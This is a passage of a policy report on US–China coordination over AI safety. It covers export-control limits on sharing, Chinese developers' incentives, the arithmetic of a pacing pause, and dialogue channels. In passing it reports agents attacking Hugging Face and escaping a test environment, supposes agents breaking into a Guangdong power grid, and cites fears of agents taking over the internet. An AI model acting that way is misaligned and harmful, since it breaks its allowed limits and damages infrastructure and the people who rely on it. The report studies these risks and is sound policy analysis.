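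### What a US laboratory can share

The table assumes a US laboratory and a Chinese developer. China's own export controls may still limit what comes back.

| Information or action | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers, system cards and test code | Free, including to Zhipu | Published information is generally outside the EAR |
| Draft of a joint paper that both sides intend to publish | Free | The EAR treat drafts sent to co-authors for publication as published |
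| General description of how the company organises its testing | Free if it contains nothing proprietary | Non-proprietary descriptions are outside the EAR |
| Unpublished test method, to an unlisted developer | Legal review | It may be controlled technology, and the developer's status can change |
| Unpublished test method, to Zhipu | Barred without a licence if it counts as technology | The Entity List covers everything subject to the EAR |
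| Contribution to a public safety standard | Legal review | The exclusion covers only lightly controlled technology |
| Private warning about an incident or jailbreak | Legal review, prepared in advance | It may contain attack methods, and publishing it could help attackers |
| Test access to a US model | Legal review and an exception to company policy | Terms of service exclude Chinese customers, and a government order may apply |
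| Joint pause or common release date | Antitrust review, preferably with official clearance | It limits what competitors offer |
| Prices, customer plans and launch schedules | Treat as barred | Competitors could use them to coordinate sales, and safety work rarely needs them |
| Unreleased weights and training code | Treat as barred | Export rules may require a licence, and the recipient could build a competing model |
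| Details that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon | Barred | US law restricts Americans' support for weapons proliferation anywhere in the world |

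## Judging whether a Chinese company has reason to take part

Even where both countries' laws allow an exchange, a Chinese company has to want it. The September 2026 debate on pacing is a hard test of that willingness, because a company gives up more by pacing than by any other form of coordination. Chinese officials, newspapers and engineers also replied quickly to the debate.

### Amodei's argument

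In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it, not to stop training. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

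In his plan, companies first admit embedded evaluators, then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and finally democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Chinese companies take part only in the last step, through their government.

Amodei argues that the second step has a limit, because if US companies slow down by more than their lead over China, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible", as quoted by Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI. OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가* lists the measures he proposes, including a ban on exporting advanced chips to China and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation. It adds that Altman and Musk publicly supported pacing but did not endorse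 these measures. Chinese readers of Amodei's essay therefore saw a call for restraint alongside a plan to leave China further behind.

### What officials, newspapers and companies replied

On 14 September, Reuters asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger US security. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the global governance of AI. The next day he added that no single country or company could produce an effective solution. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium said on the Trivium China Podcast that she took the official statement as a rejection of a coordinated slowdown. OhmyNews interpreted it as an objection to a US company writing the rules. That reading fits Guo's reported answers better, because he didn't rule out a slowdown in either.

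The state newspapers were more direct. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily said the proposal aimed "to blunt China's AI advance", win favourable policy in Washington and keep investors enthusiastic. China Daily compared the three US companies to a club that writes its membership rules before it announces the guest list. But its article also called for the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone.

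Global Times, another state newspaper, concentrated on motives. Its *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) points out that the essay appeared a day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares. The timing is suggestive, but the argument could still be right. In the same article, Liu Dian of Fudan University makes a better objection, which could be true even if Amodei is entirely sincere. Liu argues that established leaders can afford audits and safety tests, while later entrants would struggle to.

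*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes the telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua predicting that no company would actually slow down. Events have partly contradicted him, since pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. But incidents forced those delays, which were not part of an agreement with competitors.

The companies themselves said much less. The best-known reply from inside a company came from the DeepSeek engineer who distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI. ABC Color's *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026) names him as Liu Shengyu. He published his reply on his personal WeChat blog on 13 September. Irene Zhang reports in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) that five days later DeepSeek had neither supported the post nor asked him to take it down.

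The passages Zhang translates from Liu's post are about who should control the most advanced AI, though news reports presented the post as a rejection of the slowdown. Liu wants this AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and compares Anthropic's control of it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He also describes the race as a trap. He writes kernels, the low-level code that makes AI run efficiently on chips, and expects AI to match him within six months or a year. Yet he sees no point in holding back, because other companies would continue and end his career anyway. An agreement that bound every developer would address that complaint, but not his distrust of the people proposing it.

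Ten Chinese companies released 16 models in September, including image and voice models, according to a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported by 聯合新聞網. Most of this work must have begun before Amodei published his essay on 12 September. DeepSeek, for instance, released V4.1-Flash two days earlier. The releases show how fast the companies were moving, but not that they had considered his proposal and refused it, although they are often cited as the companies' real answer. Alibaba's announcement on 22 September is better evidence of a response. The company plans a Qwen model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, compared with about 2.4 trillion for its August flagship.

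### Reasons to stay out

A company that is behind has more to gain from speed. Kyle Chan observes in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that Chinese developers are trying to move faster to narrow the gap with US models. Their investors presumably expect that too. NDTV Profit reports that Moonshot has raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and that DeepSeek was close to completing a $12 billion round.

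Many of these companies also use open weights to win customers. A company with the second-best model can't easily charge as much as the company with the best one, but it can offer a low price and a copy that customers can control and adapt. Nikkei cites figures from Artificial Analysis showing that the same tasks cost about 20 to 50 times as much with Anthropic's most advanced model as with new models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. MiniMax made a similar offer in July, when it promised to support open-source development and priced its H3 video model at less than a third of the usual rate for high-resolution output, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*.

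The strategy has brought Chinese companies many users. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads in Hugging Face's spring 2026 report, and developers had built more than 113,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. In the first week of September, Chinese models processed almost half of the text that passed through OpenRouter and led US models for the nineteenth week in a row. Downloads earn nothing by themselves, and other companies can sell access to an open model. But downloads make a developer's models familiar, and some users will pay the developer to run them.

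Moonshot or DeepSeek would therefore lose a selling point by agreeing to keep weights closed, while Anthropic would lose nothing. Amodei has not asked for a general ban on open models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* quotes him in July calling them a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities. That condition is becoming harder for Chinese companies to meet, as GLM-5.3's results on cyberattacks show. The commercial case for open weights is also weaker for a company with other ways to make money, such as Alibaba, which kept its latest flagship closed.

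Chinese companies also see less urgency. According to Chan, they too work on recursive self-improvement but believe it is still far from taking off, because they have less computing power and progress more slowly. Policymakers seem to agree. Chan is generalising about many people, though his account matches what Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai. Even if the companies are right about their own laboratories, they could be wrong about the danger, because a system that accelerated out of control in San Francisco would also affect China.

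### Reasons to take part

The clearest reason for a company to take part is its exposure to cyberattack, a reason that holds whatever the company believes about superhuman AI. According to Chan, a US-based security company used AI to build an experimental tool that could rapidly compromise WeChat accounts. WeChat has 1.4 billion monthly users, so Tencent could lose a great deal from another developer's carelessness. The head of China's main security agency has warned that AI-led attacks could now hit critical infrastructure, pointing to recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

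Regulators are also paying more attention to agents and loss of control. Chan reports that a senior CAC official warned of "extreme loss of control" after the US incidents. The Standardization Administration, working with the CAC, has said that people must monitor AI development because it may go beyond human control. China's regulators still focus more on political content and social stability. But a company that expects rules on agents has a reason to learn early how others test agents, and to influence the standards before they become compulsory.

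Schaefer thinks a major incident is the one thing that could change Beijing's mind about open-weight releases. A Chinese developer that depends on open weights therefore has a reason to care about its domestic competitors' safety, since one company's accident could lead to restrictions on all of them. But waiting for such an incident would be a poor plan for foreigners. Based on China's handling of COVID-19, Schaefer expects the government would refuse to work with outsiders and keep what happened to itself.

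Access to foreign markets is a plausible motive, although no Chinese developer is known to have joined a safety arrangement for that reason. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then test the model and report serious incidents, wherever it is based. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs are about twice that size. A company that wants European customers for such a model needs a credible way to test it in any case, and shared methods would save it some work.

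Liability gives less reason to cooperate, at least for developers of open models. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sells an agent as a service is more exposed than one that only publishes weights. Lawsuits are therefore probably a bigger risk for Tencent and Alibaba than for a start-up whose model other businesses run.

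### How large the gap is

How much a slowdown would cost either side depends on how far apart they are. The main estimates cover different models and different skills.

| Estimate | Lag | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open models | About 4 months | Open models against the best models of any kind, on general capability |
| Epoch AI, Chinese models | About 7 months on average | Chinese models against the US frontier, by date of public release |
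| UK AISI | 4 to 7 months | Leading open models against closed ones, on cyber tasks |

The first and third figures group models by openness rather than nationality, so they include any leading open model from the United States and exclude Alibaba's closed flagship. The seven-month figure is the most direct comparison of the two countries, but it may be too low. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly.

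Global Times prefers to cite a finding from Stanford's AI Index that the gap between the top US and Chinese models has shrunk to 2.7%. This figure compares scores at one moment, so we can't infer from it how long a Chinese company would need to catch up.

### What a pause would cost the leader

A simple model shows what Amodei's ceiling means. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and stops for p months. Each month, the follower advances by g leader-months, where a leader-month is the progress the leader normally makes in a month. The lead left at the end is

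L − gp

With a lead (L) of 4 months and a pause (p) of 3 months, a follower working at the leader's usual speed (g = 1) would cut the lead to 4 − 3 = 1 month. At half that speed (g = 0.5), the remaining lead would be 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 months. The leader would lose its whole lead after a pause of four months in the first case and eight in the second. Both values of g are assumptions.

Amodei's ceiling corresponds to g = 1, where every month of pause shortens the lead by a month. Slowing down for long enough to lose three months of progress would have the same effect as stopping for three months. This creates a problem for his aim of gaining a year or two. With a lead of seven months, a one-year pause would leave the United States five months behind if g were 1, and one month ahead if g were 0.5. The United States could pause for a year and stay ahead only if g were below about 0.58, or if China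 slowed down too.

Several things could make g smaller, and most stem from the follower's dependence on the leader. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the cycling practice of riding close behind another rider to save energy. A Chinese laboratory can distil US models, copy techniques that have already worked, and buy training data and practice environments months later at a fraction of the price. If US laboratories stopped producing new models, the Chinese laboratory would have less to follow.

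The ChinaTalk article's estimate of how much this matters starts from computing power. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, calculates that the leading US laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation recovers about half of that lead for China. The article concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any drafting. The evidence for the distillation estimate is thin, and much of it comes from DeepSeek's experiments with R1. Tighter chip controls, better defences against distillation, or safety delays by the Chinese companies would also lower g.

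But g would probably change during the pause. A follower that is four months behind still has four months of the leader's published work to learn from when the leader stops. It might keep close to full speed at first and slow down only as it runs out of work to copy. A value of 0.5 is therefore more plausible for a long pause than for a three-month one.

If US labs kept developing models but delayed releasing them by six months, Chinese labs would go about six months without new US models to learn from. A ChinaTalk article argues that this could maintain or even widen the real gap between US and Chinese models, and that the United States could regulate without an agreement with China.

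Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, objects to measuring the US advantage in months. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, so it could run about nine times as many copies of its models even if Chinese models caught up. He also estimates that a leading US laboratory could do research about 1.9 times as fast as an equally capable Chinese one, which would help it regain a lead it had given up to work on safety. His argument depends on China not getting many more chips. It also applies better to national power than to misuse, because running more US systems would not prevent a criminal from downloading a dangerous Chinese model.

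The same arithmetic gives the follower's loss from joining. If both sides paused for three months, the follower would give up the ground it could have gained, which is three months at g = 1 and one and a half months at g = 0.5. The larger g is, the more the leader needs Chinese participation and the more a Chinese company would lose by agreeing to pause.

### Whether any lead would be enough

Qian doubts that a larger lead would ever persuade Washington to slow down. People there told her that stricter controls on China would make them more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. US policy suggests to her that the answer is always "the larger, the better".

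Qian attributes this to several fears that benchmarks can't settle. When models show China behind, people point to its engineers, electricity or data instead. Qian argues that none of these would let China overtake the United States during a slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn more of that power into computing. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so laboratories in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, material.

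US officials' statements support her. In a clip played in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China as "trailing substantially" and in the next sentence said that the United States had to keep its lead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed a slowdown even though he said the United States was ahead, and that he told reporters "whoever wins AI wins".

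Those who want a larger lead first can reasonably reply that a larger L allows a longer pause, whatever g is. Amodei calls the lead "breathing room", and Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes him as expecting his measures to widen it significantly over the next three to five years. Some of the measures should also reduce g. On this view, building the lead is part of preparing to slow down.

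The reply would be stronger with a figure for the lead required. Someone who wants a six-month pause, assumes g = 1 and insists on staying two months ahead needs an eight-month lead. With g = 0.5, five months is enough, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate of the present gap. Supporters of a larger lead could dispute these assumptions, but they won't have answered Qian's objection until they state their own. A Chinese company has even more reason to ask for the figure, because the policies meant to secure that lead restrict its access to chips and US models.

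### Which forms suit a follower

Sharing test methods is the form of coordination that best suits a company trailing the leading developers. It takes little computing power, doesn't delay releases, and saves a smaller safety team from repeating others' work. It may also prepare the company for rules that Chinese regulators are likely to write.

A Chinese company also has reason to want incident warnings. If it is several months behind the leader, it will probably face some of the same problems later, so an account of how agents escaped a test environment could help it avoid the same accident. Sending warnings is less attractive because it means admitting a fault to competitors and may conflict with Chinese law. A foreign company can therefore expect to send more warnings than it receives at first.

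A common promise suits a follower if it applies to all its competitors and sets it back only days or weeks, as Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3 did. A company could keep its open-weight business if it promised to run certain tests before publishing weights, but not if it promised never to publish them. It has reasons both for and against agreeing to comparable tests before release. Good results would help it sell abroad, but bad ones could embarrass it just before a launch, so it will want to receive them privately first.

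On present terms, pacing does not suit a company that is behind. It would give up its chance to catch up because of a danger its leaders consider distant, at the request of competitors who openly want to widen the gap. A credible US slowdown would remove part of its fear of losing to OpenAI, and an order from Beijing could address competition from local rivals. A company short of chips might also accept a delay in exchange for more computing power, but Amodei's plan offers China less of it.

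## Choosing a channel in the light of what earlier contacts produced

Even when a foreign company has something it can lawfully share and a Chinese company has a reason to want it, the two still need a way to talk. Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint statements since 2023, Chinese institutions invite foreigners to their events, and in 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. But most of the participants are academics or officials, who can't decide what DeepSeek or Anthropic does with its next model.

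### Scientists and think tanks

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together to agree on public statements. One of the main conveners is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The first statement, from a meeting near Oxford in October 2023, called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. Meetings in Beijing and Venice in 2024 produced two more statements, which included red lines that AI should not cross.

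The best-known Chinese signatories are academics. Besides Yao, they include Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet, and Zhang Yaqin, who was president of Baidu before he moved to Tsinghua. A professor's signature does not commit any AI developer, so a company hoping to meet its Chinese counterparts through IDAIS should first check where the signatories now work.

The dialogues' influence is easier to see in Chinese institutions than in companies. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, argue that joint statements and summits made AI safety a respectable policy subject in China. Some of the scientists involved then helped found CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. This sequence fits their account but does not show how much the scientists' arguments mattered. Singer and colleagues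 think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

Chinese experts also contribute to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and commissioned by the British government. For the 2025 edition, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the advisory panel, Zhang Yaqin was a senior adviser and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped to write the text. A Chinese foreign-policy think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, cited the report in May 2026 when arguing that managing AI risks had become a global issue. The report gave at least one influential Chinese institution evidence to use in a domestic debate, but it contains no recommendations for companies.

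The Singapore Consensus of 2025 is closer to engineers' work. More than 100 researchers met in Singapore that April to set priorities for research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them in use. They pointed out that some safety research gives no competitor an advantage and so can be shared, as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. Staff of the leading US developers attended, along with academics from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The priorities are not binding.

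Chinese companies are easier to find at government-run events. Alibaba and Tencent were on the British government's list of participants at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments six months later, and staff from four of the nine main developers contributed to the World Internet Conference's report in 2026.

Track 2 dialogues are unofficial talks between experts from different countries, sometimes with officials or company staff present in a private capacity. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, heads a security centre at Tsinghua that has long held such talks with US think tanks. Organisers usually keep attendance private, so public accounts don't establish which Chinese companies have sent people. A foreign company should ask the organiser whether anyone who trains or tests models will attend.

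These talks mainly produce ideas that officials can later use. In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter collected several in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Fu's centre, thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint exercises, shared terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wanted the countries to exchange incident reports and test methods. She said China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

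Four months later the two governments agreed on an incident channel. The United States made the formal proposal, and nobody has shown that the Chinese experts' articles influenced it. But Chinese negotiators could accept it as an idea their own advisers already knew.

### CnAISDA

CnAISDA is the most obvious Chinese body for a foreign government or safety institute to contact. After Britain and the United States announced their institutes at Bletchley Park, several Chinese groups seemed to want to become China's equivalent. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and new websites claimed to represent a Chinese national institute. The government avoided choosing between them by supporting a network of existing institutions. Two of these, at Tsinghua and in Shanghai, hosted CnAISDA's launch at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025.

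CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and a think tank under the industry ministry. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the US–China talks from 2026, names no commercial developer among them. CnAISDA can introduce a visitor to people who know the companies, but it can't speak for the companies.

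CnAISDA's standing with the state is also unclear. Fu wrote that it had government support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish which department provided the support. They suggest the NDRC, China's economic planning agency. In June 2025 they found no sign that CnAISDA had separate staff, research teams or a budget, and its website appeared to exist only in English. The UK's institute, by comparison, began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese, which suggests that it is addressing two audiences.

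Singer and colleagues proposed the Shanghai conference of July 2025 as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home. The result was mixed. CnAISDA's members used the conference to launch the revised AIIA commitments, which showed that they could get a text in front of the industry, but the text contained no thresholds and no duty to stop. A year later, Asia Society still described CnAISDA as a network that tests no models itself, although several members do.

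The Beijing Academy is on the Entity List, which creates a legal complication for US companies. A US company that wants to brief CnAISDA's members together should therefore use public material or leave the Academy out of the technical part.

Other countries have had more contact with these institutions than the United States has. Singapore worked with the Beijing Academy on red-teaming, and the UK institute has approached Chinese organisations. As of Asia Society's analysis, US officials, including those at CAISI, had not engaged seriously with China's safety community. A British or Singaporean body is therefore a plausible go-between, though it would have to follow US export rules if it passed on US technology.

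### Routes to the companies through Chinese hosts

Concordia AI may be the most practical first contact for a foreign company. Asia Society calls it the most active Track 2 link between the Chinese and Western safety communities. Its staff also test models, so they know the technical subject. It hosts safety forums at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Chinese developers already come to show their products. The developers' staff can attend a meeting there without travelling to the United States.

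Concordia AI can arrange an introduction and help both sides understand each other's terms. It cannot commit a company to anything, and a conference speech by a company's researcher does not commit the company either. A foreign visitor should use the forum to find the person responsible for testing, then ask for a separate meeting about one narrow subject.

The AI Industry Alliance reaches more developers at once than any expert dialogue. Seven of the nine main developers signed its commitments, and its secretariat at CAICT has already persuaded 18 companies to describe how they carry them out. CAICT could send a question or a reporting template to all the signatories, and they would have reason to answer because CAICT belongs to a ministry that can turn voluntary commitments into rules.

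The same connection to the ministry limits how frank the companies will be, because a manager who tells the alliance about a dangerous test result may also be telling a regulator. The alliance is therefore better suited to joint public documents than to confidential warnings.

Standards work is slower but has the fewest legal problems. Both US export law and China's draft export controls make allowances for it, as they do for few other technical exchanges. In early 2026 China created a working group on technical standards for AI safety and security under Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes the group as part of how Chinese institutions are starting to deal with the subject.

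A standard can settle how to run a test or record a result, and companies can send engineers to discuss it without admitting to a failure of their own. Standards work is too slow to deal with an ongoing incident, because working groups take months or years to agree on a text, while a developer may replace its flagship model within weeks.

### From Geneva to Beijing

The first official US–China meeting on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation. China sent officials from its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, with support from its science, planning, internet and industry agencies. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as preparation for later talks. US officials complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and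 Chinese officials complained about chip controls. The two sides published no joint statement and agreed on no project.

The one concrete result came six months later, in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement is narrow, includes no way to verify compliance, and imposes nothing on AI companies, but it showed that the two governments could agree on a limit to the use of AI.

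Then the official talks stopped for nearly two years. Asia Society blames how both governments staffed them. Generalist diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva channel, and no agency with technical knowledge or authority over frontier models had a reason to keep it going after the US election. Politics mattered at least as much. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy in the Biden White House, recalls on ChinaTalk that senior Trump officials openly mocked AI safety when they took office. He thinks the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos changed their minds in spring 2026.

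Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in mid-May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry announced on 19 May that they had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, but the White House made no formal announcement at the time. Trump told Fox News that agreeing on guardrails was "a little hard" while the countries were competing. Treasury Secretary Bessent was more definite, saying he wanted a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists.

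Bessent also expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. They took about four months.

### New York and the September agreement

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, days before Xi's visit to Washington. According to the Reuters preview in Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), the US side wanted to discuss cooperating to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks. Afterwards Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Business Standard, *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026).

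The Chinese account was vaguer. A Xinhua report in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". In *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Stanciuc (2026) noted that the negotiators had kept chip controls out of the AI talks and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. Excluding chip controls made it easier to reach some agreement, but left one of the main Chinese complaints unaddressed.

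Before the talks, Washington reportedly also planned to propose that laboratories in both countries police themselves and share safety data. This proposal would have mattered most to the companies, but it remains unconfirmed and is not among the announced results. A foreign company should therefore not tell a Chinese one that the two governments have endorsed such an exchange.

The Chinese government decided quickly, and by the end of the Washington summit on 25 September, both governments had announced an AI dialogue and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), they would use the dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,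 reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The Chinese text was similar but used the term "AI" instead of "super intelligence".

Neither government published a definition of an incident or named the people who would answer a call. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. A wide definition would produce many calls and possibly many arguments, but a narrow one might exclude the early warnings that would help another developer most.

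Trump also limited what the dialogue could become. He told reporters after the summit that the United States would not slow down and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Sharing an incident warning is compatible with that position, but joint testing of unreleased models would be much harder to reconcile with it, and pacing harder still.

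The two countries' earlier crisis lines are not encouraging. Lim and Kok note that in 1999 US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A telephone line fails if officials won't answer until their leaders have decided what to say. Sun Chenghao of Fu's centre nevertheless thinks the AI channel could work without much trust, because it only requires both sides to recognise that they are vulnerable. Agreed contacts and procedures could help them establish the facts before either assumes it is under attack.

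### November: a promise of more and an oral understanding

The South China Morning Post reported in October that technical teams from the US and China were holding regular talks on the incident framework, according to UA.News' *US and China discuss AI framework ahead of Xi-Trump meeting*. The report relied on unnamed sources, but it suggests that officials were doing some work below the leaders' level.

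In a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent described a wider agenda than the exchange of views announced in September. He expected the governments to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him. The companies know more about testing before release than the governments do, but Bessent gave them no role in his published remarks.

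Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026) has the fuller quotation. This agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Bessent did not explain what makes a military action "major", or whether human involvement means approving each decision or supervising a system.

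Neither government is known to have put the understanding in writing. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents Bessent's version alongside Xinhua's, in which Xi called for the countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi's words similarly and mentions no military agreement. The White House had not yet published its account when the first detailed reports appeared. Until one side puts the understanding in writing, it is best treated as Bessent's account of a conversation.

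It is also unclear whether the dialogue has met since September. Both governments had announced an exchange for November, but as of early December no formal session was publicly known. The technical teams may have met without announcing it, or officials may count the discussions around Shenzhen as the exchange. The leaders were due to meet again in December at the Miami summit of the G20 group of large economies, which gave both bureaucracies another deadline.

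No company is known to have a seat in the dialogue or a role in the incident channel. Lim and Kok list the absence of private companies among the proposal's weaknesses, and Asia Society argues that any agreement will need a way to bring in the laboratories as well as CAISI, CnAISDA and the Frontier Model Forum. Companies may have advised their own governments in private, but that would not give a US laboratory a contact at a Chinese one.

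### Why agreements stall inside the two governments

Presidents can agree to talk about AI without having anyone who can carry out their agreements. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know how to test a frontier model have little power over it, and the officials with power often can't judge the tests.

CAISI has the US government's largest group of experts in testing frontier models. It tests models by voluntary agreement with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it can't stop a release. Its position in Washington has been unstable. The White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, in April 2026 after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while the government introduced its new review of frontier models. The ban was short or had exceptions,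 since CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July.

Bessent leads the dialogue because it grew out of trade talks. He has access to the president but only a small staff, and the Treasury has not traditionally worked on AI. The National Security Agency has far more technical capacity, but an intelligence agency is an awkward partner for China in an opening conversation. The Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a classified setting since April 2024, and its knowledge would help if the talks turned to weapons, but none of these bodies controls the whole subject.

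China's foreign ministry can negotiate general principles but lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct other ministries. The commerce ministry controls exports, but the NDRC can intervene in cases involving strategic technology. The CAC licenses public services and answers to a Party commission where Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds a senior position. The security ministries and the armed forces have their own interests. Foreign negotiators may never meet the officials whose consent matters most.

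Suppose AI agents under test at a US laboratory broke into a Guangdong power company's computers. The company would probably count as critical infrastructure, so it would have at most an hour to report the intrusion to the police and to the department that protects its sector. The laboratory might alert CAISI or a US cyber agency. American officials would then have to decide whether the event was an incident under the agreement, what they could disclose and who should call China. The Chinese official who answered might know nothing about the report in Guangdong and would have to ask the police and the security services. Meanwhile, either government could mistake the agents' behaviour for a deliberate attack.

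The two sides could shorten this process if each named one office allowed to share technical facts before the politics are settled, but neither has publicly done so.

A lack of political will, as well as bureaucracy, can cause delays. China's AI content labels spread quickly because one regulator wanted them and had the power to require them. China and the United States also moved from proposal to agreement in five days that September, once their leaders wanted a result. Progress is likely to be slowest where a promise needs technical work from several agencies and no leader is pressing for it. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one or two years and produce several limited arrangements instead of a treaty.

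Asia Society thinks biological and nuclear misuse may be easier first subjects than cyber, since neither government wants more people to be able to make such weapons, while accusations of hacking already divide them. Sheehan suspects Chinese officials worry less than Americans about attacks by foreign terrorists. Gewirtz disagrees, pointing to the Party's habit of planning for the worst. If Sheehan is right, Americans making a proposal on bioweapons would need to explain why the weapons also threaten China.

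### Which channel to use

The table matches each form of coordination to the channels that exist now.

| Form of coordination | First choice | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | A public standard or a joint paper, with Concordia AI making introductions | Slow, and unsuitable for details that would help an attacker |
| A common promise | CAICT and the AI Industry Alliance | The companies will write with their regulator in mind |
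| Warning of a grave incident | The government channel, once it has named contacts | No public definition of an incident and no known role for companies |
| Comparable tests before release | A Chinese evaluator and a third-country institute running the same tests separately | Nobody is known to have arranged this, and each developer would have to agree |
| Pacing | The two governments | It is not on the announced agenda, and Trump has rejected a slowdown |

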